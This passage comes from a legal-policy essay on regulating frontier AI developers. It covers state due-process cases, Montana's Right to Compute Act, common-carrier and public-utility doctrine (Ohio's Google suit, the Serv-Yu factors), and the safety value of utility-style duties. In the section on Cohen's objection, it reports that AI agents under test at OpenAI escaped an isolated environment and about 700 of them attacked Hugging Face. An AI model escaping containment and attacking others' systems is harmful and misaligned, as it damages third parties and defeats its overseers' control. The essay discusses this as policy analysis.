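The more serious challenge comes from state courts. A state's highest court has the last word on the state's constitution and can read its due process clause more strictly than the Supreme Court reads the federal one. In *Patel v. Texas Department of Licensing and Regulation* (2015), the Texas Supreme Court struck down a rule that made eyebrow threaders, who remove hair with a loop of cotton thread, complete 750 hours of training. As many as 320 of those hours had nothing to do with health, safety or threading. The court held that the rule violated the Texas constitution because its actual effect on threaders was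 so burdensome as to be oppressive. In 2020 Pennsylvania's Supreme Court applied a similarly demanding test to revive a holiday rental manager's challenge to a requirement that she qualify as a full real estate broker. In 2023 Georgia's highest court struck down a licence requirement for people paid to help mothers breastfeed.

If Texas imposed the audit duty, evidence of what audits find would help the state defend it, since a Texas court might look at the rule's real effects and not just at what legislators could have supposed. The state would still have a good chance of winning. The challengers in all three cases were people shut out of low-risk work, and *Patel* compares the burden of a rule with the interest it serves. An audit that costs a large company some money to reduce the risk of a catastrophe looks very different from hundreds of hours of irrelevant classes. A licence that delayed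 a model's release for a year on trivial grounds would be harder to defend. None of these state rulings would apply to a federal statute.

### Right-to-compute laws

Legislators can also tighten the test themselves. The Montana Legislature's *Right to Compute Act* (2025), which the governor signed that April, requires government restrictions on privately owning or using computational resources for lawful purposes to be "demonstrably necessary and narrowly tailored to fulfill a compelling government interest". NetChoice, a technology trade group that backed a similar New Hampshire bill, fairly calls this strict scrutiny, the test courts use for laws targeting protected speech.

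The act defines "computational resources" to include algorithms and machine learning as well as hardware, and the restrictions it covers include any "test" or "permit". That seems to describe the example statute's audit and licence. Whether the act covers the disclosure duty is less clear, because a developer that publishes a safety framework can go on using its computers as before. The operative section also refers, in clumsy grammar, to restrictions "which infringes on citizens' fundamental rights to property and free expression". The state would argue that this phrase sets a condition, so that the strict test applies only after the developer has shown a real infringement, while a developer would read it as a description of every restriction on computing.

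Montana's act has no general exception for safety. An earlier draft recognised only compelling interests "in public health or safety", but the legislature dropped those words. The final act defines a compelling interest as one "of the highest order in protecting the public" that less restrictive means cannot achieve. Its examples are fraud, harmful deepfakes, nuisances caused by data centres, and risk policies for critical infrastructure run by AI. The list is open-ended, and preventing mass deaths would surely qualify.

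Montana's difficulty would be in justifying the means. Under *Lee Optical*, it could defend audits by saying they might help, but its own act would require it to show that they were necessary and that a milder measure, such as disclosure alone, would not be enough. That could be very hard to show for risks that have not yet materialised.

The act requires only that whoever deploys an AI system running critical infrastructure write a reasonable risk management policy, which they may do after deployment. It places no safety duty on the company that trained the model. Two sympathetic accounts, *How Some States Are Resisting Unnecessary AI Regulations* (Lee and Castro, 2025) and *Right to compute moves forward in other states* (Mackinac Center, 2026), overstate the act's protections by describing a duty to let humans take back control of these systems, which the enacted text does not contain.

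### Whether Montana has bound itself

The act covers "any law" made by the state, but it is an ordinary statute, and one legislature generally cannot bind the next by ordinary statute. Montana's legislature could repeal the act, or pass the example statute with a clause that makes it apply despite the act. Even without that clause, courts usually prefer the later and more specific of two conflicting statutes. State agencies, counties and cities cannot override the act in these ways, and it probably matters most for them. Its placement in the Montana code, in a chapter on state agency actions that affect private property, also suggests this. The act does not restrict Congress, and it disclaims any effect on federal law.

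A developer might argue that the right is constitutional as well as statutory. The act's findings state that the property and free-expression clauses of Montana's constitution already "embody the notion" of a fundamental right to use computing tools. If Montana's courts agreed, no later legislature could repeal the right. But courts decide what a constitution means, and they can consider the legislature's opinion without being bound by it. Montana's Supreme Court has been bolder than most in this area. It held in 1996 that the state constitution protects a fundamental right to pursue employment, but in 2006 it added that nobody has a fundamental right to a particular job or to work free of regulation. The second ruling would weaken a developer's claim to a right to train models without an audit.

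New Hampshire considered putting the right in its constitution, where ordinary legislation could not override it. Under the proposed amendment, set out in the New Hampshire Liberty Alliance's *CACR6 (2025) Detail* (2025), the right to use computation resources "shall not be infringed", and limits that "unreasonably burden" it were banned. The amendment had no safety exception, although the word "unreasonably" would have given courts some room to uphold limits. The House rejected it by voice vote in January 2026, according to LegiScan's *Bill Texts* (2026). A separate bill for an ordinary statute like Montana's went to interim study and did not become law, as Citizens Count's *HB 1124 (2026)* (2026) records.

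Other states have moved slowly. Route Fifty's *More states look to preempt local AI laws, report finds* (2026) listed bills in Ohio, South Carolina and Virginia in May 2026, when Montana's was still the only one enacted. An Ohio House committee approved an amended bill in June, according to FastDemocracy's *Enact the Ohio Right to Compute Act* (2025). Many of these bills appear to follow a model from the American Legislative Exchange Council, a conservative group that drafts legislation for states. The council warns against broad licensing regimes in its policy toolkit, according to Broadband Breakfast's *American Legislative Exchange Council Releases State Artificial Intelligence Policy Toolkit* (2026). The example statute's licence is therefore close to what the model bill's drafters opposed. Leslie Zellers, a lawyer at a group that opposes such limits on local government, told Route Fifty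 that a right to compute has to end where the government has legitimate reasons to regulate, such as protecting children or older people from scams.

### Where the phrase survives

Some state constitutions still contain the phrase "affected with a public interest". Nebraska's allows laws to resolve disputes between employers and employees in any such business. That clause would not support the service duty, which concerns customers. The same section also allows laws to prevent "unfair business practices and unconscionable gains" in any business "affecting the public welfare". Nebraska could therefore defend a price control under that wording, or under its general police power, without invoking the older phrase.

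In utility codes, the phrase "affected with a public interest" usually appears in an opening declaration. The Federal Power Act of 1935 declares that the business of transmitting and selling electricity for distribution to the public is affected with a public interest, and Washington State's insurance code describes insurance in similar words. Legislatures use such declarations to explain why they acted, and courts may rely on them to read an unclear provision in the public's favour. The duties and penalties come from the sections that follow. A statute that only declared frontier AI to be affected with a public interest would impose no duties on developers and give utility commissions no power to regulate AI.

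## Testing whether an AI developer is a public utility or common carrier

A state that wanted to impose the service duty without a new statute would have to show that a frontier developer is already a public utility or common carrier under existing law. A lawyer would first check the definitions in the statutes. Some utility statutes cover a business only when it sells "to the public", and courts in Arizona and Iowa have used eight factors to decide whether a business does so. If no statute settled the matter, the lawyer would turn to judge-made common law, which can make a firm a carrier if it offers to serve everyone alike.

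### The statutory definition

Utility statutes usually name the industries they cover, and a utility commission has no power over the rest. Iowa's definition is part of its law on energy, communications and water, so a chatbot would have to count as a communications service to meet it. Ohio's law expressly excludes providers of "information services" from the state commission's control, as a judge noted in a 2022 ruling that Goldman quotes in *Is Google’s Search Engine a “Common Carrier”?* (2022).

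The phrase "information services" comes from federal communications law, whose definitions are the most precise and fit AI worst. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) may treat a company as a common carrier only to the extent that it provides telecommunications, which means transmitting information the user chooses, between points the user specifies, "without change in the form or content". An information service offers a capability for "generating, acquiring, storing, transforming, processing, retrieving, utilizing, or making available information", and the FCC may not regulate it as common carriage. A model that answers a question with newly written text is generating information almost by definition, and its answer has different content from what the user sent.

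The Sixth Circuit, a federal appeals court, applied these definitions to broadband in *In re MCP No. 185* (2025). The FCC had classified broadband companies as carriers in 2015, reversed itself in 2018 and restored the classification in 2024 so that it could impose net neutrality rules, which stop those companies from blocking or slowing particular websites. Another court had upheld both the 2015 and 2018 decisions because judges then had to defer to an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear statute. The Supreme Court ended that deference in 2024, so the Sixth Circuit interpreted the statute itself. It held that a broadband company offers an information service because it gives customers the capability to retrieve data stored elsewhere. The FCC objected that telephone companies would then offer information services too. The court replied that a telephone company only transmits what a speaker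 creates and does not give access to stored data.

That dispute concerned internet service providers. Both sides agreed that websites and apps provide information services, and the FCC's own list of what they do included "machine learning capabilities". The judges quoted the list only in passing, but it means that even an agency arguing for a broad reading of "carrier" had treated AI as an information service. If a future FCC changed its position, it could no longer count on the courts to defer to it.

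### Serving everyone alike

The main modern statement of the common-law test is Judge Wilkey's opinion in *National Association of Regulatory Utility Commissioners v. Federal Communications Commission* (*NARUC v. FCC*, 1976). The FCC had ordered cable television companies to set aside channels that anyone could lease, and had barred states from regulating two-way, non-video messages on them. But federal law gave the FCC no power over common carriage within a single state, so the court had to decide whether leasing these channels was common carriage. It held that most of it would be and ruled against the FCC.

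Under Wilkey's test, a carrier must undertake "to carry for all people indifferently". The service need not be useful to everyone, and the law need not require the carrier to accept all customers if it does so in practice. A company that decides case by case whether to serve a customer, and on what terms, is not a common carrier. For communications, Wilkey added a second requirement, that customers "transmit intelligence of their own design and choosing".

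Parts of the decision would help a state that wanted to classify an AI developer as a common carrier. The FCC's rules required cable companies to ban gambling and obscenity on the leased channels and allowed lower prices for non-commercial users, yet Wilkey still considered the service open to all. By that reasoning, a developer that forbids some uses or gives universities a discount could still be a carrier. Wilkey also judged each activity separately, so a company can be a carrier in one line of business and not in another.

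He even accepted that a customer might determine the content of a return message "implicitly". A state could argue that anyone who writes a prompt implicitly determines the model's reply. That argument probably relies too heavily on one word. The cable company leased out a line and did not control what travelled along it, whereas a developer trains the model that writes the reply.

### Solar panels on a city roof

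A company that sells a product named in a utility statute may still not be a utility. In *SZ Enterprises, LLC v. Iowa Utilities Board* (2014), Eagle Point Solar proposed to install solar panels on a building owned by the city of Dubuque. It would own and maintain the panels and sell the city all their output by the kilowatt-hour, at a price that rose 3 percent a year. The panels could not power the whole building, so the city would still buy electricity from Interstate Power, which had the exclusive right to serve the area. If Eagle Point was itself a public utility, the contract would be illegal because it would violate Interstate Power's exclusive right.

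Iowa's utilities board ruled that anyone selling electricity by the kilowatt-hour was a utility. The Iowa Supreme Court disagreed, with two justices dissenting. Justice Appel, writing for the majority, pointed out that under the board's rule, an engineering class that sold solar power to a nearby farm would have to file tariffs with the state.

Iowa's statute covered companies that furnish electricity "to the public". Since 1968 the state's courts have taken this to mean sales to enough of the public to "clothe the operation with a public interest". The phrase from *Munn* thus survives in Iowa as a way of reading a utility statute, long after it stopped limiting what a legislature may regulate. To apply it, the court used eight factors from an Arizona gas case of 1950, *Natural Gas Service Co. v. Serv-Yu Cooperative*:

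1. What the company actually does.
2. Whether it has dedicated its property to public use.
3. Its articles of incorporation, authorisation and purposes.
4. Whether it deals in a commodity in which courts have generally found a public interest.
5. Whether it monopolises its territory or intends to.
6. Whether it accepts substantially all requests for service.
7. Whether it serves under contracts and reserves the right to discriminate, which is "not always controlling".
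8. Whether it competes, or might compete, with businesses that are clothed with a public interest.

Appel considered the transaction an ordinary bargain between a willing buyer and a willing seller. The panels were no more dedicated to public use than the building's insulation. The city was still on the grid, so nobody would lose power if the panels failed. Eagle Point had no monopoly, designed each installation for a particular roof, and could turn customers down. Appel set aside the articles of incorporation as inconclusive.

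Appel found competition with the regulated utility the hardest factor to weigh. The board feared that solar companies would take the most profitable customers and leave everyone else paying for the grid. Appel conceded that this argument had "considerable appeal", but found no evidence of how large the effect would be. He called weighing the factors a practical judgment, not a mathematical exercise.

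Before going through the eight factors, Appel named two reasons the public might have an interest in a sale. The seller might have far more bargaining power than the customer, for which he cited *Wolff*, or people might depend on a steady supply of something essential. Most of the factors are evidence of one or the other.

The factors leave judges a lot of freedom, and Justice Edward Mansfield objected in dissent that the majority had substituted its own views on energy for the board's expertise. Florida's Supreme Court had reached the opposite result in a similar case, *PW Ventures*, holding that selling electricity to even one customer was selling to the public. In both the Iowa and Florida cases, the company was selling electricity, which the statute named. A court can use the factors to decide whether sales of a listed product are public enough, but not to add a product to the list.

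### Justice Thomas and the platforms

The idea that digital companies might be common carriers gained prominence in April 2021, when Justice Clarence Thomas wrote a separate opinion in *Biden v. Knight First Amendment Institute*. An appeals court had held that President Trump violated the First Amendment by blocking critics on Twitter. Trump then left office and Twitter removed his account, which had 89 million followers, so the Supreme Court vacated the ruling as moot. Thomas agreed, but thought the bigger issue was that a private company could silence a president "at any time for any or no reason".

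Justice Thomas's opinion, most of which appears in The Volokh Conspiracy's *Justice Thomas Suggests Rethinking Legal Status of Digital Platforms*, proposed two old doctrines that limit a company's right to exclude people. The first was common carriage. He wrote that platforms carry information from one user to another, and that the dominant ones resemble utilities because much of their value comes from the size of their networks. He gave alternatives little weight unless they were comparable, noting that a traveller can always avoid a toll bridge by swimming the river. The second doctrine was public accommodation, which covers businesses that serve the general public, such as hotels and restaurants, and does not require them to carry anything or have market power.

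Thomas wrote only for himself and did not say that platforms already were carriers. He noted that Congress did not appear to have passed a rule treating them that way. The law professor Eugene Volokh reads the opinion as a tentative argument about what legislatures could do, which seems right. Thomas also conceded that "of public interest" hardly helps define a carrier, because it describes most things.

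Public accommodation would fit an AI developer better than common carriage, because it applies to services that don't carry anything. But Thomas observed that courts disagree about whether federal accommodation laws apply beyond physical places. A duty not to exclude customers is also only half of the service duty, since it would not let a state approve prices.

### Ohio's suit against Google

On June 8, 2021, Ohio's attorney general, Dave Yost, asked a state court to declare that Google Search was both a common carrier and a public utility. He objected to Google's "self-preferencing", or placing its own products above rivals' products. The Ohio Attorney General's *AG Yost Gets First-Of-Its-Kind Court Decision in Google Lawsuit* (2022) lists travel reservations, shopping and consumer reviews among the services he thought Google was squeezing out.

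Ohio had no statute making search engines carriers, so Yost relied on the common law. According to Fore's *Court Green Lights Ohio AG's Case to Declare Google a "Common Carrier"* (2022), the state's definition comes from a 1921 telephone case. Under that definition, a carrier transports persons or property for hire and claims to be ready to serve the public impartially, up to the limit of its capacity.

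In May 2022, Judge James Schuck dismissed the public utility claim but let the carrier claim continue. He noted the exclusion for information services, and reasoned that the public had no legal right to demand a search engine and that Google could close its own at any time. Although Google had 90 percent of the market, he thought losing its search engine would cause little harm compared with a water company shutting off its pipes, because people could type in the address of another search engine.

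The carrier claim survived mainly because a judge at that stage must assume the alleged facts are true. Ohio alleged that Google carried information and that users paid for searches with their data. Judge Schuck also thought Google's stated mission, to organise the world's information and make it "universally accessible and useful", could count as an offer to serve the public. Goldman, a law professor and scathing critic of the suit, called the mission statement puffery and complained that nobody had explained whether Google was supposed to be a carrier for searchers or for websites.

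Three years later, after considering the evidence, Schuck ruled for Google. His decision of August 15, 2025, quoted in Goldman's *Google Search Isn’t a “Common Carrier” (DUH)*, found that Google compiles a new results page for each query while the user's internet provider carries the query and the page, so Google transports nothing for anyone. Ohio argued that Google serves everyone alike because it answers anyone who asks. Schuck replied that Google selects what each user sees and openly says so.

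Yost appealed, arguing that Schuck should have recognised information as a good that a company can transport, according to Perlman's *Ohio Asks To Revive Google Common Carrier Case* (2025). Bloomberg Law's *Ohio’s Bid to Regulate Google Faces State Appeals Court Pushback* (2026) reports that at the hearing in April 2026, Presiding Judge Andrew King noted that ChatGPT and Gemini also answer users' queries, and wondered whether a win for Ohio would open their developers to regulation as well.

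On June 8, 2026, five years after Yost sued, King and two colleagues upheld Schuck's decision. *Google Isn't a Common Carrier, Ohio Court of Appeals Rules* (The Volokh Conspiracy, 2026) quotes King's opinion at length. He reasoned that a traditional carrier delivers goods or messages substantially as it received them and does not "create the cargo". He was willing to assume that Google might have a duty to transmit a user's query faithfully, but Ohio's complaint was about the search results, which Google had created itself.

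King also rejected the claim that Google serves the public indifferently, partly because it fit poorly with what carrier law does. Courts had traditionally asked whether a carrier's rates were reasonable, but Google charges searchers nothing, so there was no rate to review, and any duty would have applied to the content and order of the results. He added that carrier duties might conflict with federal communications policy and would regulate speech, citing *Moody v. NetChoice*, the Supreme Court's 2024 decision on how social media companies moderate posts.

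An intermediate Ohio court's decision does not bind courts elsewhere, but much of King's reasoning would apply to AI. A developer has a stronger defence than Google on carriage, because a model writes its whole reply, while a search page at least links to other people's websites. Its defence on price is weaker, because a developer that sells access to its models charges a rate that a court or commission could review.

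### Scoring paid access to a model

A developer that sells access to its models as OpenAI and Anthropic do lets anyone in a supported country open an account, accept standard terms and pay a published price for each token, the word or piece of a word that a model reads or writes. The terms forbid uses such as building weapons, and the developer can suspend accounts that break them. Large customers may negotiate their own contracts, and some models go first to selected users. The developer may also refuse whole groups of customers. In September 2025, for example, Anthropic announced that it would stop selling to companies majority-owned by firms from countries it does not serve, including China.

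The developer falls outside the Ohio and federal definitions, and probably outside Iowa's. A state would have a respectable common-law argument that the standard accounts are open to all. The published prices and uniform terms look like those of a carrier, and the ban on weapons work resembles the ban on gambling, which Wilkey did not see as an obstacle. Suspending a customer for breaking a general rule is also different from choosing customers individually. Negotiated contracts and selective releases are individual decisions, but since Wilkey judged each activity separately, they would not necessarily stop the standard accounts from counting as open to all. The state's case would fail on the carriage requirement, because the developer creates what it delivers.

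The *Serv-Yu* factors would matter only if a legislature had added AI models to a statute like Iowa's and left the courts to decide which sales were "to the public". A developer would then be much closer to the line than Eagle Point was:

| Factor | Does it favour utility status? | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Actual business | Mostly yes | The developer sells a metered service, on standard terms, from computers it controls |
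| Dedication to public use | Unclear | Anyone eligible can buy, but the developer has made no promise to keep a model available |
| Articles and purposes | Slightly, at most | A mission to benefit humanity is not an undertaking to serve every customer |
| Public interest in the commodity | Unclear | Many businesses use AI models, but courts have no tradition of treating them like water or power |
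| Monopoly | No, on present evidence | Several developers sell competing models |
| Accepting nearly all requests | Yes for standard accounts | Sign-up is open, apart from excluded countries, owners and uses |
| Contracts and the right to discriminate | Slightly against | The developer negotiates large contracts and can refuse customers, though this does not settle the matter |
| Competition with regulated businesses | No | The developer takes no customers from a regulated utility |

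Appel's opinion shows why adding up the rows would be a mistake. Both of his underlying concerns, unequal bargaining power and reliance on an essential supply, depend largely on whether customers can go elsewhere.

The White House accord has six signatories, which roughly indicates how many large developers compete in the United States. Customers can also download and run models that other companies have released publicly, and no seller can cut off access to those. A state would reply, as Thomas did about platforms, that alternatives count only if they are comparable. If only one company's model could do a particular job, its five rivals would be little help to a customer who needed that job done. A business that has built its software around one model may also find switching slow and expensive.

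The best evidence might come from the forced suspension of Anthropic's most advanced models in June 2026. In 2022, Schuck had to imagine what would happen if Google shut down its search engine, but a court considering an AI developer could examine what Anthropic's customers did. The developer would look like one search engine among several if most of them moved to a rival within days, and more like the water company if hospitals or banks had to stop important work.

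On the evidence so far, the developer would probably win, but less easily than Eagle Point did. That could change quickly if one developer gained a large lead over the others or if businesses came to depend on models for work they could no longer do themselves.

### What courts may find and legislatures may declare

Ohio argued that Google Search was "affected with a public interest", as Hale and *Munn* used the phrase, because it had become so central to modern life. Judge King accepted that Google had enormous influence, but held that the doctrine gives a constitutional justification for legislation and does not let judges impose carrier duties on a company that neither transports anything nor offers to serve everyone alike. A court that followed him would therefore not impose those duties on an AI developer merely because AI had become indispensable.

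A legislature has far more freedom. Since *Nebbia*, it can regulate a business without first showing that the business fits an old category. It could add AI models to the list in a utility statute, or impose the service duty directly without using the word "utility". The common-law requirement of carriage would not prevent this, because a statute can replace common-law rules. The legislature could also satisfy the requirement of indifferent service by ordering such service. In *NARUC*, there was no record of how cable companies treated customers on the leased channels, and Wilkey accepted the FCC's order to serve them first come, first served as an adequate substitute.

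A state law that classified an AI developer as a carrier would still have to comply with the Constitution and federal statutes. King thought that a state law treating search engines as carriers might conflict with the federal decision to leave information services outside carrier regulation. That risk is real but uncertain. Broadband Breakfast's *Sixth Circuit Tosses Net Neutrality* reports that state net neutrality laws stayed in effect after the Sixth Circuit's ruling, so classifying a service as an information service does not automatically override state duties.

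King also repeatedly invited the legislature to act, and said that concerns about Google might support a narrow law promoting transparency. In *Google Search Isn't a Common Carrier (duh)*, Goldman thinks the invitation means little, because King had also written that carrier status would trigger First Amendment scrutiny instead of avoiding it. Goldman may be too pessimistic, at least about AI, because King was largely concerned about the state controlling which results Google shows, and a state could require developers to sell access at a fair price without controlling what their models output.

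A legislature that wants to impose a duty to serve would do better to specify which companies have that duty and what it requires than to declare them public utilities. The label can trigger other rules. Classifying Eagle Point as a public utility would have made its contract with the city of Dubuque illegal, because Iowa allowed only one electric utility to serve the area.

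## What public-utility regulation would add to AI safety

Even if a legislature may impose a public utility's duties on AI developers, it still has to decide whether those duties would make anyone safer. Most scholars who favour these duties started from the worry that a few companies would gain too much power over everyone who depends on them, rather than from concerns about safety.

### Why some scholars want new utilities

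The legal scholar K. Sabeel Rahman helped revive the idea in *The New Utilities* (2018), mainly with finance and internet platforms in mind. He applied it to services that are cheaper to produce on a large scale, that many other activities depend on, and whose users are easy to exploit. He proposed separating the essential service from its owner's other businesses, requiring the owner to treat customers fairly, or having the government supply a basic version. The first two criteria are easy to show for a frontier model, because it costs a lot to train but little to copy and other businesses build on it. Exploitation is harder to show while customers can switch to another developer.

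*An Antimonopoly Approach to Governing Artificial Intelligence* (Narechania and Sitaraman, 2024) makes the fullest case for applying utility law to AI. It divides the industry into four layers: chips, cloud computing, models and applications.

They found the chip layer extremely concentrated. ChatGPT, for example, ran on processors that Nvidia designed and the Taiwanese company TSMC made. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) described Nvidia as still the world's leading AI chipmaker in December 2026. Some developers now have an alternative. Anthropic, for example, agreed in October 2025 to use up to a million of Google's own chips.

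Amazon, Microsoft and Google dominated cloud computing in 2024, and together they accounted for a little over 60 percent of worldwide spending in 2025, according to Synergy Research Group. Developers have become less tied to any one of them. OpenAI relied on Microsoft's cloud when the article appeared, but signed a $38 billion contract with Amazon in November 2025.

The argument has held up least well at the model layer. Narechania argued in 2022 that machine learning has features of a natural monopoly, a market that one firm can supply more cheaply than several, but several large developers still compete. Even more firms compete in applications, though most applications depend on the same few suppliers.

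Narechania and Sitaraman conclude that this structure is stable enough to regulate even while products change quickly, and that rules set in advance would work better than antitrust suits brought afterwards. They argue that if a single company or site supplies something critical, its failure could damage infrastructure and the wider economy. They also suggest that harms such as bias and loss of privacy may partly result from market structure. This is plausible for privacy, since a company with captive customers can collect more of their data, but much less plausible for catastrophic misuse. A developer with five close rivals may have more reason than a monopolist to cut its testing short, so a policy that increased competition could increase that danger.

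### What each tool would do

Almost all the safety value of an entry licence comes from testing whether an applicant is fit to operate, rather than whether the market needs another supplier. Congress dropped the test of need for domestic airlines, but a new airline must still prove that it is "fit, willing, and able" to operate. A similar test for AI would let a regulator turn away a developer with poor security or too little money to run its models safely. A test of need might slow a race between developers by limiting their number, but it would also protect existing developers, even careless ones, from more careful newcomers.

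The duty to serve does little to prevent harm directly, and the best safety argument for it is that it could help people defend against attacks. If a model can find flaws in software, the people who maintain that software need it at least as soon as attackers do, but without that duty a developer might offer it first to its biggest customers. Equal treatment could also protect outside researchers. Developers' terms often forbid attempts to get around a model's safeguards, so a researcher who tests those safeguards and publishes embarrassing results risks losing access.

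Price approval could work for or against safety. Utility commissions usually set prices that cover a company's costs plus a return on its invested capital. If a commission regulated all the main developers, each could recover the cost of testing from its customers without a rival undercutting it. But the economists Harvey Averch and Leland Johnson showed in 1962 that when the permitted return exceeds the cost of raising capital, a company gains by investing more than it needs. An electricity company, for example, might build too many power stations. A frontier developer's capital is largely chips and data centres, so the same formula might reward it for training larger models.

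Separating business lines would remove some conflicts of interest. A company that owns both a model and a popular search engine can release a new model to hundreds of millions of people at once, and may lose market share if it waits. An independent cloud company might also be more willing to report a customer's suspicious training run than one that owned a share of the customer. But the independent company would still earn money from the run, so a legislature that wanted such reports would have to require them.

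Utilities generally need permission before they abandon a service. A hospital that used a model to check prescriptions would benefit if AI developers faced a similar rule, but a developer that discovers a dangerous flaw must be able to withdraw the model at once. The government must also be able to order this, and in June 2026 it forced Anthropic to suspend its most advanced models. A sensible continuity rule would let the shutdown go ahead and require the developer to keep a fallback ready, such as an older model.

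### Cohen's objection

Most of these tools govern the terms on which a company sells something. The law professor Julie Cohen bases an objection on this in *Public Utility for What?* (2026), arguing that utility regulation deals well with access to a system and its outputs, but badly with how a company configures the system and what goes into it.

Cohen writes mainly about training data. Much of it comes from internet platforms that companies designed to track people's behaviour and that encourage particular kinds of content. She says this origin leads models to present invented information as fact and sometimes to produce antisocial material. Requiring a fair price would fix neither problem. She also compares controlling a road, which gives power over the traffic on it, with controlling mapping data, which gives power to steer people and vehicles across a whole city. A rule that opened the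 road to everyone would not limit the power that comes from the data.

Her argument applies at least as strongly to the dangers that safety laws address. In July 2026 AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped a supposedly isolated environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models and data. About 700 agents carried out the attack, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026). The harm did not depend on anyone buying access to the agents, so rules on price and service would not have prevented it. The example statute's licence would not have prevented it either, because a developer needs one only before releasing a model. The audit duty might have helped if the auditor had examined how OpenAI contained models during testing.

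The best reply to Cohen is that utility regulation has long covered more than access. Many state commissions review electricity companies' plans for new power stations, and more than half the states have required utilities to obtain some of their power from renewable sources. Grid reliability is a closer parallel to AI safety. In August 2003 power lines in Ohio touched overgrown trees, and the failures that followed cut off power to about 50 million people in the United States and Canada. Two years later Congress made the industry's voluntary reliability standards enforceable, with federal approval and penalties.

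Cohen instead reads the history of energy and water regulation as evidence that the traditional model was inadequate for such problems, and her argument is stronger. Legislatures had to add the rules on planning, fuel and reliability. The reliability standards also bind city-owned and cooperative power systems whose prices federal regulators do not set, so the standards do not depend on price regulation. The reply does establish the more modest point that a utility commission's permanent staff, access to the company's books and power over its income would help a safety regulator. Congress could give a safety regulator the first two without asking it to set prices.

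### When a developer should refuse

The duty to serve has never been absolute, and AI developers would need exceptions to it because a careful developer must turn some customers away and keep some models from the public. An innkeeper could refuse a violent guest, and an electricity company can usually disconnect a house without notice if its wiring is dangerous. Courts and legislatures have differed on who should judge the danger.

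Federal law lets an airline refuse any passenger or property it decides "is, or might be, inimical to safety." In *Williams v. Trans World Airlines* (1975), a federal appeals court sided with an airline that had refused to carry a fugitive after learning that the FBI considered him dangerous. The court asked whether the decision was reasonable given what the airline knew at the time, and did not require the airline to prove that the man would have done anything dangerous.

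Railways have less freedom to refuse cargo. In the 1970s several tried to stop carrying radioactive materials as common carriers, and the Interstate Commerce Commission did not let them. A federal appeals court upheld the commission in *Akron, Canton & Youngstown Railroad v. ICC* (1979). Other federal agencies had set safety rules for these shipments, so a railway could not declare the cargo too dangerous when the shipper had met them.

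The railway approach would be risky for AI. Suppose a regulator licensed a model under the example statute and the developer then discovered that customers could use it to design a pathogen. If the licence settled the question of safety, the service duty would require the developer to keep selling the model until the regulator changed its mind. Safety rules for radioactive cargo rest on decades of experience with materials whose properties are stable. Regulators have no comparable experience with frontier models, so a statute with a service duty should follow the airline approach.

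An equal-treatment rule with a safety exception would also need a procedure for checking safety claims, because a developer could use safety as an excuse to refuse a customer. In June 2025 Anthropic sharply reduced the access of Windsurf, a coding start-up, to its models after press reports that OpenAI would buy the company. An Anthropic co-founder said it would be odd to sell Claude to OpenAI and also mentioned limited computing capacity, neither of which is a safety reason. The rule would aim to stop developers from cutting off customers because of their ties to a competitor, while still letting them cut off someone who asks for help with nerve gas.

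Senator Mark Warner's *AI AGENT Act of 2026*, a discussion draft from June 2026, shows what such a procedure might look like, although it concerns a different kind of access. It would let people appoint an AI agent to shop, post or manage accounts for them on large online platforms, and would bar the platforms from blocking those agents. It would not require developers to sell their models. The draft covers services with more than 50 million customers or subscribers in the United States, and its list of consumer-facing providers includes AI services, so a very popular chatbot could have to admit other companies' agents.

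Under the draft, a platform must maintain an interface for agents on "fair, reasonable, and nondiscriminatory terms". Companies that offer agents must register with the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the federal consumer-protection and competition agency. The platform must set privacy and security standards for agents so far as a threat makes them reasonably necessary, and must file the standards with the FTC, which publishes them. When it refuses an agent, it must:

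- give the agent's provider its reasons;
- report the refusal to the FTC;
- allow the provider time to meet the standards (provisionally 14 days), during which it may keep the agent out.

The provider can appeal a refusal, and the FTC may order access if the refusal was arbitrary, capricious or unsupported by the information the platform submitted. Fees must be proportionate to the cost, complexity and risk of providing access. For fines, a violation counts once for each user it affects.

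Warner introduced the bill as S. 5051 on July 21, 2026. According to Davis Wright Tremaine, the introduced version keeps the rule on fair terms and the reporting and review of refusals. The firm adds that the bill does not settle who pays when an agent exceeds its user's instructions and that compulsory access might give attackers more ways into a platform.

A law on access to models could borrow much of this procedure, with changes. Giving a company two weeks to meet the standards makes sense when the problem is a security flaw, but a customer who seems to be building a weapon should not get that chance. The Warner draft also makes refusal reports public after removing personal and business-sensitive details. A detailed explanation of a refusal over AI misuse could teach others how to avoid detection, so the regulator should receive it confidentially.

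A duty to serve is easier to reconcile with withholding a model from everyone than with refusing particular customers. At common law, a carrier had to provide only the kind of service it offered to the public, and a developer has not offered an unreleased model to anyone. Staged releases are harder because a business left out of the early group will complain of discrimination. The statute could permit them if the developer chose early users by published criteria related to safety, such as responsibility for defending important software.

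### Nuclear power's two regulators

Another way to keep the duty to serve from weakening safety is to have different agencies oversee service and safety, as electricity law does. The U.S. Supreme Court examined that arrangement in *Pacific Gas & Electric Co. v. State Energy Resources Conservation and Development Commission* (*PG&E*, 1983).

In 1976 California stopped approving new nuclear power plants until a state commission could find that the federal government had approved a proven way to dispose of high-level nuclear waste permanently. Two utilities sued, arguing that federal law left nuclear matters to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). The Supreme Court unanimously upheld the moratorium. Justice Byron White wrote that the federal government controlled radiological safety, while the states kept their traditional authority over electricity prices, the need for new plants and the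 kinds of plant a utility could build.

California won because it gave an economic reason. Without somewhere to send the waste, reactors might fill their storage and have to close, leaving customers to pay for expensive plants that produced no power. White wrote that a moratorium based on safety would have entered a field Congress had reserved for the federal government. He accepted the state's stated purpose and declined to look into its legislators' motives. Justice Harry Blackmun, joined by Justice John Paul Stevens, agreed with the result but thought a state could refuse new reactors over safety fears too.

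So the NRC regulated a power station's safety, while state officials judged its cost and usefulness. The NRC's authority does not depend on whether the owner is a utility. It also licenses small research reactors at universities, which sell no electricity. Congress also separated safety regulation from the promotion of nuclear power. The NRC's predecessor, the Atomic Energy Commission, did both until Congress split it in 1974, after years of complaints about the conflict.

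Economic regulation can still undermine safety regulation. Some states tied a utility's income to how much power its reactors produced. In a 1991 policy statement, the NRC warned that schemes with sharp penalties or short measuring periods might tempt operators to keep a reactor running when they should shut it down. A commission that set AI prices could make a similar mistake by rewarding a developer for uninterrupted service, so the safety regulator would need the power to object.

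*PG&E* could also help a state if Congress took over AI safety and left economic regulation alone. The state might then defend a limit on frontier models by pointing to costs for customers. But White's reasoning relied on the wording of federal nuclear law and on the states' long history of regulating electricity. States have no such history with AI, and Congress could displace both their safety rules and their economic rules.

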